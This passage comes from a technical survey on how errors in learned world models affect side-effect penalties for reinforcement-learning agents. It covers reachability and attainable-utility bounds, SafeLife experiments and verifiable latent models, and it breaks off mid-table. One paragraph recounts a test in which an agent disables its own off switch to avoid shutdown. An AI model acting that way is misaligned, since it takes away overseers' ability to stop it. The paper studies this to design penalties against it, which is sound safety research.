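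For the mending vase, L_V is about 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the bound again equals the actual error of 0.50. The calculation doesn't use a distance between intact and broken vases. A checker can also estimate the first of the two expectations by averaging the model's values over real next states. However, each auxiliary value needs a separate check, whereas one value of L_P covers every reward with a known Lipschitz constant. L_V is also still a maximum over all states and actions, including those with no data.

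Timor and colleagues also found that measured sensitivities can be much more informative than global constants. They derived a formula for dividing a data budget between learning the dynamics and learning the reward. With global constants, the formula's predicted ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on the linear control problems. When they measured how much the value changed as they perturbed the model, the prediction was typically within 6%, though on a different set of problems, with smooth nonlinear value functions. They caution that measuring these sensitivities may be impractical at scale.

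Reaching the accuracy these bounds require may also take a lot of data. In a synthetic environment where small neural networks had to imitate other networks of the same kind, Timor and colleagues found that the average squared error in predicted next states fell as N^(−0.11), where N is the number of training transitions. At that rate, halving the squared error takes more than 500 times as much data. The squared error in predicted rewards fell as N^(−0.96), so about twice the data halved it. The exponents depend on the environment and the networks, and they describe average errors. The global bounds need the worst-case error, which can fall more slowly.

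## From value error to error in the side-effect penalty, 2018 to 2020

The bounds so far limit the error in a single value computed with a learned model. A side-effect penalty combines many differences between values at the current state s and the baseline state b, so a certificate also needs a bound on the penalty's error, derived from the errors in those values.

### Two values and two errors

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one formula:

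d(s; b) = Σ_i w_i f(V_i(b) − V_i(s)).

Here V_i is a reachability or an auxiliary value, and the weights w_i are equal and add up to 1. The function f replaces negative numbers with 0 for relative reachability and takes the absolute value for attainable utility.

The error bound below follows directly from this definition and is not a published theorem. Let a hat mark whatever the model computes. The model's difference V̂_i(b) − V̂_i(s) is wrong by at most its error at b plus its error at s. Neither version of f can enlarge that discrepancy, because two numbers that are 0.3 apart are still at most 0.3 apart after truncation or after taking absolute values. Averaging over i gives

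d(s; b) ≤ d̂(s; b) + Σ_i w_i (E_i(b) + E_i(s)),

where E_i(s) is the size of the error in V̂_i(s), or any upper limit on it.

If the simulation lemma limits every value error to B, the allowance is 2B. To keep the penalty within 0.05 of the truth at γ = 0.99, the model can then misplace only about 0.00026 of the probability per step, half the limit for a single reachability value. The allowance is too large when both errors have the same sign. If the model overestimates the reachability of the charger by 0.1 from both s and b, the errors cancel in the difference, but the bound still adds 0.2.

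Inaction rollouts introduce error a second time, because both the simulated states and their values come from the model. The average over a rollout is the value of a policy that always does nothing and collects V_i as its reward. Lobel and Parr's bound therefore applies again, with B as the reward error. When the model assigns 0.01 of the probability to the wrong next states at each step and γ = 0.99, the limit on each error rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

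The scale factor in the 2019 version of attainable utility is another source of error. Turner and colleagues divide the summed changes by the summed auxiliary values of doing nothing, which also come from the model. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, the predicted changes add up to 0.9, and the predicted scale is 2. The predicted penalty is then 0.45. If each of the four values (acting and doing nothing, for each reward) could be wrong by 0.1, the changes could add up to 1.3 and the scale could be as low as 1.8, so the upper limit on the penalty is about 0.72. The 2020 version divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, which the designer knows exactly.

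The bound carries over to the future-task penalty if both the world and the model are deterministic, because the penalty then equals relative reachability. If either is stochastic, the future-task value can be well off even when reachability is nearly right. Suppose the model predicts that the earlier goal, which is one or three steps away with equal probability, is exactly two steps away. At γ = 0.9, the model's reachability is wrong by less than 0.005. But the future-task value, which depends on the slower of two runs, is 0.77 in the world and 0.81 in the model, an error more than eight times as large.

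The simulation lemma still covers this case if we treat the agent and the reference agent as one process whose states are pairs. If the model misplaces p of the probability for each agent, it misplaces at most 2p − p² for the pair. With fixed policies, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the error of one such value rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

### The broken vase

Suppose the vase is intact in the baseline state b, but the robot has broken it in the current state s. For the single target "vase intact", the true reachability is 1 from b and 0 from s, so the true penalty is 1. Under the model that gives a broken vase a 0.01 chance of mending at each step, the reachability from s is 0.50, so the computed penalty is about 0.50.

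If a checker uses only the fact that no value error exceeds 0.50, it must add 0.50 twice, once for state s and once for the baseline state b. The resulting limit of 1.50 is vacuous because the penalty cannot exceed 1. But b is also the target state, and the reachability of a state from itself is 1 by definition in any model, so the error at b is 0. Adding only the error at s gives a limit of 1, which is the true penalty.

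That limit is still the maximum possible value, though no lower limit would be correct. The benefit of separate errors is easier to see in the full penalty, which averages over both targets. The robot is already in the state "broken", so it has lost nothing on that target, and the term is 0 whatever the model predicts. The limit on relative reachability is then ½, which is again exact and well below the maximum of 1, whereas the uniform error would give a limit of 1.25.

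Inaction rollouts make the model's reported penalty less accurate in this example. The broken vase has time to mend during the simulated wait, and once it mends, the reachability of the target "intact" counts as 1. The reported penalty for that target falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while the true penalty stays at 1.

Before the robot acts, it must also predict whether the vase will break. In its model, the probability of breakage is 0.02 for each pass through the gap, but the true probability is 0.10. For the target "intact", without rollouts, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 in the model and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 in the world. The model's figure is ten times too low because the two errors multiply, so a correct limit needs an allowance for both. The checker first replaces the penalty of 0.50 with its limit of 1, which gives 0.02. It then adds the 0.08 error in the probability times the largest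 possible penalty, which brings the total to 0.10.

### Limits on one side

An overestimated penalty makes the robot too cautious, but only an underestimate can make a certificate false. For relative reachability, the checker therefore needs just an upper limit on each baseline value and a lower limit on each current value:

d(s; b) ≤ Σ_i w_i max(V_i^high(b) − V_i^low(s), 0).

The recursion over sets of possible models gives both the upper and lower limits. When the chance of mending was between 0 and 0.02, it bounded the reachability of "intact" from "broken" between 0 and 0.66. Only the lower limit matters here, and it gives the correct penalty of 1. The attainable utility penalty also counts increases, so it needs upper and lower limits at both states.

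The lower limit is easier to prove than the upper one. Reachability is a maximum over policies, so a single policy that works is enough to establish a lower limit, while an upper limit has to cover every policy the agent could follow. If a checker proves that a repair plan succeeds within ten steps with probability 0.9, the reachability is at least 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81.

A checker could avoid that work by using 1 as the upper limit for every target, which is always valid and needs no baseline. But this would penalize the robot for losses it didn't cause. Suppose a room has ten vases and three were broken before the robot arrived. There are 1,024 combinations of intact and broken vases, and only 128 are still reachable. Even without discounting, the upper limit on the penalty for a robot that does nothing would be 0.875, although its true penalty is 0.

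A proposition in the appendix of the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues allows another shortcut. If the agent can get from s to b, and from b to s, with certainty within k steps, then the best achievable values in the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. This holds because an agent in s can go to b first and then do whatever it would have done there. If the achievable values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound is 1 − γ^k, which is about 0.10 for ten steps at γ = 0.99.

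The same reasoning works when the return is uncertain. On that scale, no value can fall by more than 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) is the reachability of the baseline from the current state. A single lower bound on R(s; b) therefore limits the loss for every target and auxiliary reward, whereas exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. The bound is useful when the robot moves a box that it can push back. If the robot breaks a vase, R(s; b) is 0 and the upper bound on the loss is 1, the same as if it had broken a hundred. Turner and colleagues note that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to preserve access to the starting state.

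### A baseline nobody observes

A robot can test its model's predictions only for the actions it takes. The baseline depends on the prediction for doing nothing, which the robot can test only by doing nothing, and then it can't observe what acting would have done. Data from other occasions can help, but the situations may differ. For example, a robot that pauses only when the room is quiet will observe that nothing happens when it pauses, which may not be true when the room is busy.

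The baseline error depends on when the imagined inaction begins. With the stepwise baseline, b is one step away from a state the robot has observed. If the model misplaces 0.01 of the probability per step, this prediction adds at most 0.01 to the error in the expected penalty. If inaction begins at the start of the episode, the misplaced probability can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, after 100 steps. Krakovna and colleagues recommended this second baseline in 2020 because it handles delayed side effects better, but it requires a much more accurate model.

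Even exact transition probabilities may not determine the penalty. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. The penalty should therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion.

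A transition function gives the probabilities of each action's outcomes separately, without specifying how the outcomes of different actions are linked. Suppose the vase ends up broken 10% of the time whether the robot acts or does nothing. The robot may have changed nothing, or it may have saved the vase whenever the person would have hit it and broken it equally often on other occasions. For the target "intact", the average penalty is 0 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The same transition function fits both, so a certificate would have to use 0.10. Simulating the two futures independently doesn't solve the problem, because it gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 even to a robot that does nothing. In a simulator, one can fix the random seed so that both futures share the same chance events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

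Chaotic dynamics cause a similar problem without any chance events. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that the inaction state is then well defined only if the starting state is known exactly, since a slight uncertainty can lead to completely different outcomes. Their SafeLife benchmark therefore compares averages over 1,000 states with and without the agent. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it tenfold would take 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley use full simulations only to score agents, and suggest that an agent could learn its own approximate simulator to estimate side effects during training.

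Attainable utility without rollouts avoids predicting b, because it compares two actions in a state the agent has already observed. The baseline error then becomes an error in the value of the noop. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step changes the auxiliary value by only 1 relative to the noop, because after a noop the agent could still disable it one step later. Relative to actual shutdown, the change would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996. Their model-free agent, which had no rollouts, failed this test for that reason.

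### Exact targets in a continuous space

Relative reachability gives a reward for arriving at one exact state. In a continuous space, this reward jumps from 1 at the target to 0 everywhere else, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The DeepMDP bound multiplies the transition loss by a constant that depends on K_R, the Lipschitz constant of the reward, so it gives no finite limit here. Enlarging the target to a region doesn't help, because the reward still jumps at the region's edge.

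The definition itself also fails if the robot's movements include any continuous noise, because the probability of landing on one exact point is then 0. Nearly every target has a reachability of 0 from both s and b, so the penalty is close to 0 whatever the robot breaks. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a related problem in SafeLife, where almost every state an agent visits in a stochastic level is unique.

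The softened target from 2018, with its reward of e^(−δ) at distance δ, solves both problems. Krakovna and colleagues define reachability in this case as

R(x; y) = max over π of (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))],

where x_t is the state after t steps. They prove that this reduces to ordinary reachability if δ is 0 at the target and infinite everywhere else.

A designer can choose how sharp the target is by using e^(−δ/w), which has width w and Lipschitz constant 1/w. If the latent model neither stretches nor shrinks distances (K_P = 1) and γ = 0.99, the DeepMDP bound limits each softened reachability error to 99·L_P/w, where L_P is the worst-case transition loss. The penalty compares two such values, so its error is at most 198·L_P/w. Keeping this bound below 0.05 requires the model to predict positions to within a quarter of a millimetre if the width is one metre, or 2.5 micrometres if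 it is one centimetre.

A wide target allows for larger prediction errors, but it may also cause the penalty to miss some of the damage. If a broken vase is at distance c from an intact one, the room with the broken vase still gets e^(−c/w) of the full reward for the target "intact". The penalty registers at least 95% of the loss only if c is at least about three times w. The designer can shrink w or increase c to meet this condition, but either change loosens the bound. Shrinking w raises the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and increasing c raises the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics wherever a small change in the robot's path decides whether the vase breaks.

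Exact targets don't cause this problem in a discrete latent space, because the total variation version of DeepMDP needs no smoothness. But for distances other than Wasserstein, Gelada and colleagues prove only their value bounds, not their theorems on how latent distance limits differences in value and in bisimulation. A checker can still use the value bound when the encoder merges two states, because the states have the same latent value and so their true values differ by at most twice the bound.

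### An agent that looks for underestimates

Errors in a penalty matter more when an agent optimises against it. Suppose the robot considers 100 plans, each with a true penalty of 0.5. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so a test on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. The lowest of the 100 estimated penalties will still be about 0.25 on average. If the plans are otherwise equally good, the robot will pick the plan with that estimate, even though the plan's true penalty is about twice as high.

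The error can also change a choice between two options. Suppose the detour around the vase reduces the robot's task reward by 0.05, and the penalty for the target "intact" has a weight of 1. The true expected penalty for driving through the gap is 0.10, which makes the detour the better choice, but the model's estimate is 0.01, so the robot drives through the gap.

A limit that holds for every state also holds for the plan that looks best, but a limit on the average error is not guaranteed to hold for that plan. The robot could also minimise the upper limit on the penalty instead of the model's estimate. Uncertain predictions would then not make a plan look better, but the robot would avoid any state where the model is uncertain, including harmless ones.

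The 2020 future-task experiments by Krakovna and colleagues show that estimation error can bring back problems that the exact penalty had solved. In the conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent with exact values and a baseline never took the dish. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent took the dish 0.05 times per episode on average. In the largest box-pushing puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent using the neural network caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without an auxiliary reward.

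### Learned auxiliary values in SafeLife

The 2020 SafeLife experiments by Turner and colleagues tested learned auxiliary values on a larger scale. The agent had to create or remove patterns of living cells while green patterns, which didn't affect its reward, stood in the way. The side-effect score was the Wasserstein distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and those that would have been there without the agent. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

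Once the encoder that supplied the auxiliary reward was ready, Turner and colleagues trained a neural network for a million steps to estimate the auxiliary value of each action. They then froze this network and trained a new agent for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. They raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent penalized heavily too early may do nothing. For most tasks they generated four sets of eight levels and ran about five trials on each set.

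The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, cells spawning at random | 39% | 111% |

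With a simpler penalty that counted changed cells, the agent caused fewer side effects than with the attainable utility penalty when removing patterns and in the levels with more green cells, but it also earned less reward. In the levels with random spawning, it usually earned no reward.

Some of the results suggest that errors in the learned values matter. For most numbers of training levels, side effects increased as Turner and colleagues gave the encoder more outputs, up to 64. Auxiliary rewards based on more outputs were harder to learn, so the network presumably estimated their values poorly. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked badly, although extra rewards had helped in the 2019 gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. In one of those gridworlds, the best discount factor was about 0.996. Performance fell at higher discount factors because the auxiliary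 values took more data to learn.

The penalty is defined with the best achievable auxiliary values, but the experiments used a network's estimates of them. Turner and colleagues did not measure the errors in these estimates, and they could not calculate the exact values because each level has billions of states. The errors E_i in the bound are therefore unknown, so the results give no upper limit on the true penalty.

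The way the network learned gives reasons to expect errors. It was trained on states visited by an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward, but the penalty applied it to states visited by an agent pursuing the task. It also estimated the value of the policy being trained, which may be lower than the value of the best policy. The discount factor was 0.97, so a consequence 100 steps away had about 5% of its full weight, although episodes in one task averaged about 780 steps.

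The main comparison scored agents on their training levels. In a separate test, every episode used a new level, and one version with a 16-output encoder still reduced side effects considerably without losing reward. Turner and colleagues nonetheless warn developers not to rely blindly on a penalty, even a well-tested one.

The penalty's weight also needed tuning. On the easy pattern-creation task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight during operation with conformal methods, which use past errors to set a threshold. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of observations. The method replaces auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions, so the guarantee cannot depend on accurate auxiliary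 values. But an undesirable outcome can still occur at any particular step even when the long-run rate is low, so the guarantee does not limit the penalty for a single action.

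## Learned latent models that a model checker can verify, from 2021

The SafeLife experiments gave no upper limit on the true penalty because nobody had measured the errors in the learned values. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) proposes a way to measure a learned model's error with a stated confidence. The method compresses the recorded behaviour of a trained policy into a world model small enough for existing verification software to examine exhaustively. It then uses further data to bound how far the model's answers can be from the truth.

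### From a trained policy to a finite model

A model checker is a program that takes a complete list of states, actions and transition probabilities and computes, for example, how likely an agent is to reach a state labelled "vase broken". Delgrange and colleagues name three: PRISM, Storm and Modest. All three need an explicit finite model, but a robot's position and speed are continuous.

The method, called VAE-MDP, starts from a policy that a standard algorithm has already trained. A variational autoencoder learns from recorded runs of this policy in the environment. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and the variational kind compresses each input to a distribution over codes instead of a single code. Here the codes are the latent states, each a short string of bits. Training also produces transition probabilities and rewards for the latent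 states, a translation of latent actions into real ones, and a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only the latent state as input. The models used 9 to 16 bits per latent state, which gives 512 to 65,536 latent states, and had up to five actions.

Some bits of the latent state are reserved for labels. If a designer supplies a function that checks whether the vase is intact, the encoder copies its output into those bits. The encoder therefore can't map an intact vase and a broken one to the same latent state, which an encoder trained only on task reward might do. The designer still has to list the labels in advance, and the method assumes the labelling function is correct.

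During training, the encoder tended to map everything to one latent state, as Gelada and colleagues had found with DeepMDP. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues rewarded the encoder for using many latent states and phased in the penalty for poor predictions. They also replayed transitions from rarely used latent states more often. Without this last measure, the model for balancing a pole on a cart ended up with two latent states. The distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals. The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so a designer would have to deploy that policy rather than the original.

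### A bound on the average error

Because latent states are discrete, the method treats any two different ones as a distance of 1 apart, and the Wasserstein distance then equals total variation. This removes the need to certify a network's smoothness. Let L_P be the local transition loss, the average total variation distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the real one, over the states and actions that the distilled policy visits in the long run. For the discounted probability that this policy reaches a labelled target, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average error over the same visits is at most

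γL_P/(1 − γ).

The proof follows DeepMDP's value bound, with two simplifications. The encoder preserves labels, so the world and the model agree on which states are targets, and there is no reward error. Reachability lies between 0 and 1, so misplacing a share L_P of the probability changes expected reachability by at most L_P. If D is the average error, then D ≤ γD + γL_P, which gives the bound D ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ).

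A second theorem concerns states that the encoder merges. Gelada and colleagues had only speculated that a bisimulation bound could hold with average losses, and Delgrange and colleagues prove one. If two states s₁ and s₂ share a latent state, their bisimulation distance, based on labels and on the distilled policy, is at most

(γL_P/(1 − γ)) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s.

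### Estimating the loss from a run

Computing L_P directly would require many samples of what follows each state and action, but in a continuous environment the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a larger quantity that needs only one outcome per visit. At each step, they subtract from 1 the probability that the model assigned to the latent state that came next. They then average the results over T steps to get the estimate.

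To determine how many steps are enough, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. The estimates of the reward and transition losses are both within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ after

T ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2ε²)

steps. For the values in their experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. The result is "probably approximately correct", meaning that it holds up to a small error, except with a small probability.

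The proof treats successive steps of one run as independent, which they aren't. Delgrange and colleagues argue that if the environment keeps returning to all its states, each transition can count "in the limit" as an independent draw from the long-run distribution. But they apply the inequality to a finite run of consecutive steps, for which this argument gives no guarantee.

Suppose a robot switches between two rooms with probability 0.001 per step. The model's loss is 0 in one room and 0.4 in the other, so the true average is 0.2. In 33,400 steps the robot changes rooms only about 33 times, and the estimated loss has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The estimate would be off by more than 0.01 in roughly three quarters of runs, whereas the formula puts that share at no more than 0.5%. A sound sample count would have to account for how slowly the influence of the starting state fades.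 If the environment resets, a checker could instead treat each whole episode as one sample.

### The measured losses

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a two-part arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They trained five models for each task. The reward loss stayed low, but the estimated transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models.

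At γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies this loss by 99. A loss of 0.2 therefore gives a limit of 19.8 on an error that can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. It falls below 1 only at a discount factor below about 0.83, at which an event ten steps away has less than a sixth of its undiscounted weight. To limit the average error to 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the loss would have to be about 0.001. If sampling error may account for half of the 0.1, the formula requires about 13 million steps to measure the loss, even if they are all independent.

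Delgrange and colleagues reply that the estimate overstates the true loss, L_P. The encoder groups many real states together, so the model has to spread its predictions over several next states. The estimate counts this spread as error, but they say the true L_P does not and will often be lower.

This is right when the environment itself involves chance. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each pass through the gap breaks the vase with probability 0.10. Its true loss there is 0. But the estimate averages 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, so a perfect model would appear to have a vacuous bound. The estimate even favours a worse model. One that predicts an intact vase every time scores 0.10, because it is completely wrong once in ten passes and right otherwise. The upper limit remains valid for both models, but a designer who uses the estimate to choose between them would pick the one that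 leaves out the damage. (The training objective of VAE-MDP is based on likelihood and doesn't have this bias, though the estimate did play a part in choosing the final models.)

But the reply fails in a deterministic environment, where each state and action has only one possible outcome, so the estimate and the true loss have the same expected value. Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 centimetre per step and the encoder divides its path into cells 10 centimetres wide. The robot stays in its cell from nine out of ten positions, so the model predicts a 0.9 chance of staying. This prediction is off by 0.1 at nine positions and by 0.9 at the tenth, for a true average loss of 0.18. The standard versions of the first four tasks have no randomness between resets, so their true losses were probably close to the estimates.

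Smaller cells don't necessarily help. With 4-millimetre cells, each step covers two and a half cells, so the model must split its prediction evenly between two cells, and the loss rises to 0.5. Total variation counts a prediction of the neighbouring cell as completely wrong, however small the cells are. A distance that treated neighbouring cells as nearly the same would give a smaller loss, but the bound would need a Lipschitz constant again.

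### Training on the bound itself

VAE-MDP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of L_P, so lowering its training loss doesn't guarantee a lower L_P. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces this objective with one that contains the local losses directly. The new objective measures the Wasserstein distance between the original policy's transitions and those of the latent model. Another term addresses the mismatch between the original policy, which generates the training data, and the distilled policy, which the guarantee covers.

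The encoder in WAE-MDP, the 2023 method, is also deterministic from the start. VAE-MDP learned a random encoder, which users had to make deterministic, or even rebuild from data, before the guarantee applied. WAE-MDP needs neither this step nor the gradual phasing and special replay that prevented collapse in VAE-MDP.

In the experiments, distillation was up to ten times faster and the latent models were generally more accurate. Some distilled policies outperformed the originals. Delgrange and colleagues also used the latent models to verify time-to-failure properties, which concern how soon an agent reaches a failure state. However, the guarantee is still derived from the losses in the same way, so the loss has to be just as small as before.

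### When the policy changes

Both methods verify a fixed policy. An agent that uses its model to find a better policy may reach states where the model has little data. In *Deep SPI*, a paper on safe policy improvement (SPI), Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study how far a policy can safely change before the agent has to collect new data.

In one example of this danger, an action leads to a region where every reward is negative. The current policy almost never takes that action, so the model's errors about the region barely affect its average loss. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to one latent state there. The best policy in the model therefore goes straight to the region, and it does worse in the real environment than the policy it replaced.

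Their theorem limits the change by comparing how likely the two policies are to take each action. Let D be the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and H the average episode length under the old policy. If D is less than 1/γ, the new policy's return from the starting state differs between world and model by at most

H(L_R/γ + K_V L_P)/(1/D − γ).

L_R and L_P are the average reward and transition losses under the old policy, so existing data are enough to estimate them. K_V is the Lipschitz constant of the model's values. The new policy must also give positive probability to exactly the same actions as the old one.

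At γ = 0.99, the largest permitted ratio is just under 1.0101, so each update can make an action at most about 1% more likely. If a robot drives through the gap with probability 0.001, raising this to 0.5 would take more than 600 updates, each followed by new data, and the robot would break vases along the way. If the old policy never drives through the gap, no update that meets the theorem's condition can make the robot start.

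The bound also requires a very small transition loss for permitted changes. With D = 1.005, episodes of 100 steps and values from 0 to 1 (so that K_V = 1 for discrete latent states), the bound multiplies the transition loss by about 19,900. Limiting the error to 0.1 then requires a loss of about 0.000005.

Delgrange and colleagues build a practical algorithm, also called DeepSPI, on PPO, which removes the incentive for large policy changes without forbidding them. They include the model's losses in the quantity that PPO limits, so changes to the encoder can't easily push the policy too far either. In a small maze, the agent had to distinguish two similar cells where the same move led to a large reward in one and a large loss in the other. Ordinary PPO merged the cells and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and earned about 8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI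 improved on both PPO and a DeepMDP agent, and its transition losses were lower than DeepMDP's.

When Delgrange and colleagues instead trained policies entirely on imagined runs, the agents learned in several games, but their median score across all games was below the baselines. These experiments measured scores and losses but did not compute the bound for any particular policy. The algorithm doesn't enforce the limit on D, so the theorem wouldn't automatically apply.

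The transition loss in the algorithm's definition has the same bias as the 2021 estimate. It averages the distance between each real outcome and the model's random predictions, and this average is smallest when the model always predicts one central outcome. If a vase breaks in 10% of passes, the model that minimizes this loss always predicts an intact vase.

### What the checked policy never tries

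These results all concern what particular policies do, but a side-effect penalty depends on what the agent could still do. On-policy bisimulation metrics have the same mismatch. If the checked policy never visits the charger, its probability of reaching the charger is 0 in both the world and the model, so the model makes no error about this policy. A model checker can also compute the best achievable probability of reaching the charger in the latent model, but the average loss does not bound the error in that probability, because another policy would visit other states and try other actions.

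In the vase example, suppose the distilled policy always takes the detour and the model predicts every step of it exactly. The transition loss and the bound are then both 0, even if the model is wrong about the rest of the room. The table lists what the same model may contain about the rest of the room, at γ = 0.99.

| Quantity | World | Model | Effect on L_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state on the detour | Exact | Exact | All of it |
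| Chance that a pass through the gap breaks the vase | 0.10 | 0.02 | None |
| Chance per step that a broken vase mends | 0 | 0.01 | None |
| Reachability of "intact" from "broken" | 0 | 0.50 | None |

As before, these errors make the expected penalty for the gap and the target "intact" ten times too low. Labels don't prevent these errors, because the model can distinguish broken vases from intact ones and still mispredict what happens to them.

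An encoder can fail in a similar way when the agent considers a different policy. *Deep SPI* describes two states that an encoder has merged because the current policy earns almost the same in both. A second action, which the current policy rarely takes, earns 2 in the common state but loses 2/ε in the other, which the agent reaches with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, always taking the second action earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average, before discounting. Merging the states was harmless under the old policy but hides the risk of the new one. A penalty would have to account for such policies even if the agent never intended to adopt them.

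States that the policy rarely visits cause a milder version of the problem, because the per-state bound divides by the share of time spent in them. If the robot spends one step in a thousand beside a broken vase, bounding the error in that state's reachability at 0.1 requires a loss of about 0.000001. By the formula above, measuring the loss that accurately would take more than three trillion steps.

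The difficulty is worse in a continuous space, where Delgrange and colleagues point out that the probability of visiting any exact state may be 0, which leaves the per-state bound undefined. Their alternative limits the difference in value between pairs of states according to their latent distance, except in a small share of visits. With an unchanged policy, exact rewards and the same constants as before, an L_P of about 0.000013 keeps the value difference between merged states to at most 0.1 in all but 5% of visits. But if a robot breaks a vase only occasionally, all its broken-vase states could be in that 5%.

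### Irreversible damage and resets

The proofs also assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy, the agent settles into the same long-run pattern of visits wherever it starts. A vase that nobody can mend violates this condition, because a robot that starts with the vase broken will never see it intact, while one that starts with it intact and takes the detour may never see it broken.

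Delgrange and colleagues said in 2021 that, without ergodicity, their guarantees still hold within sets of states that the agent never leaves once it enters. If a robot repeatedly drives through the gap, the vase eventually breaks, and such a set contains only states where the vase is broken. The long-run loss then gives no weight to the time before the vase breaks, so it would not reflect even a completely wrong prediction of the breakage probability.

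The main defence of the ergodicity assumption is that reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, and every episodic process is ergodic. At the end of an episode, the environment returns to its starting state and the broken vase is whole again. This reset is automatic in a simulator, but in a real building someone has to replace the vase.

Resets can also distort the penalty. If the checked model includes them, a broken vase becomes intact again at the next reset. Suppose the robot breaks the vase 20 steps before the end of an episode. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of "intact" is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the penalty for that target is about 0.18 instead of 1. Without discounting, the penalty would be 0.

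The 2021 method can avoid treating resets as repairs, because its bound also covers constrained reachability, the discounted probability of reaching a target while staying within permitted states. If the designer labels the reset state and forbids passing through it, the penalty counts a vase that becomes whole only through a reset as lost. The data can still contain resets, as the proof requires.

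### How a designer could close some of the gaps

One successful policy is enough to establish a lower bound on reachability, so a designer could train a separate policy for each target, such as pushing a box back to its original place, then distil and check each one. The data would come from the policy whose success matters, which would remove the mismatch between the checked policy and the value being bounded.

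Starting every episode in the state of interest would also remove the problem of rare visits. If those episodes last H steps on average and a reset counts as failure, the error in the policy's success probability from that state is at most H·L_P. This bound follows from adding up the one-step errors along an episode, as in Ariq and Ahmad's exact form of the simulation lemma, but it isn't one of the published theorems. It needs no discounting, because errors can't accumulate after an episode ends. For a return journey of 20 steps, a loss of 0.005 would keep the error within 0.1. That loss is five times what the average bound permits at γ = 0.99, but far below the 0.2 to 0.6 measured in 2021.

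For a broken vase the lower limit is 0, which leaves only the probability that the deployed policy breaks the vase. This is the probability of reaching a labelled state under the checked policy, which these methods are designed to bound. With a small enough loss, a checker could certify that a robot on the detour will rarely break the vase, without any information about the gap or about broken vases. The certificate would cover only labelled damage, and only while the robot follows the checked policy.

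In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues expect a world model with these guarantees to also support shielding, in which a verified component blocks unsafe actions, and synthesis, which constructs a policy from a formal specification. Both would require correct predictions for actions that the current policy doesn't take. A shield that used the model in the table would underestimate the danger of the gap by a factor of five, and the measured loss of 0 would not reveal the error.

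## Why permanent loss is harder to bound than delay, 2025 to 2026

Nearly every bound so far has relied on a discount factor below 1 or on episodes that end. With a discount, a delay and a risk of permanent loss can produce the same penalty. At γ = 0.99, an action that puts the target "vase intact" five steps away lowers its reachability by about 0.05, and so does an action with a 5% chance of permanently destroying the vase. A cap of 0.05 on the penalty therefore allows either action.

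At γ = 1, a target that the agent is certain to reach has a reachability of 1, however long the agent takes to reach it. Krakovna and colleagues note that the simple unreachability penalty then counts only irreversible changes. A designer worried about permanent damage wants to measure these changes, but an arbitrarily small model error can make the result completely wrong.

### The jump at γ = 1

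In the earlier vase model, a broken vase mends with probability p at each step, although in reality it never mends. The formula given for this case yields the model's reachability of "intact" from "broken", but the true value is always 0.

| p | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 |
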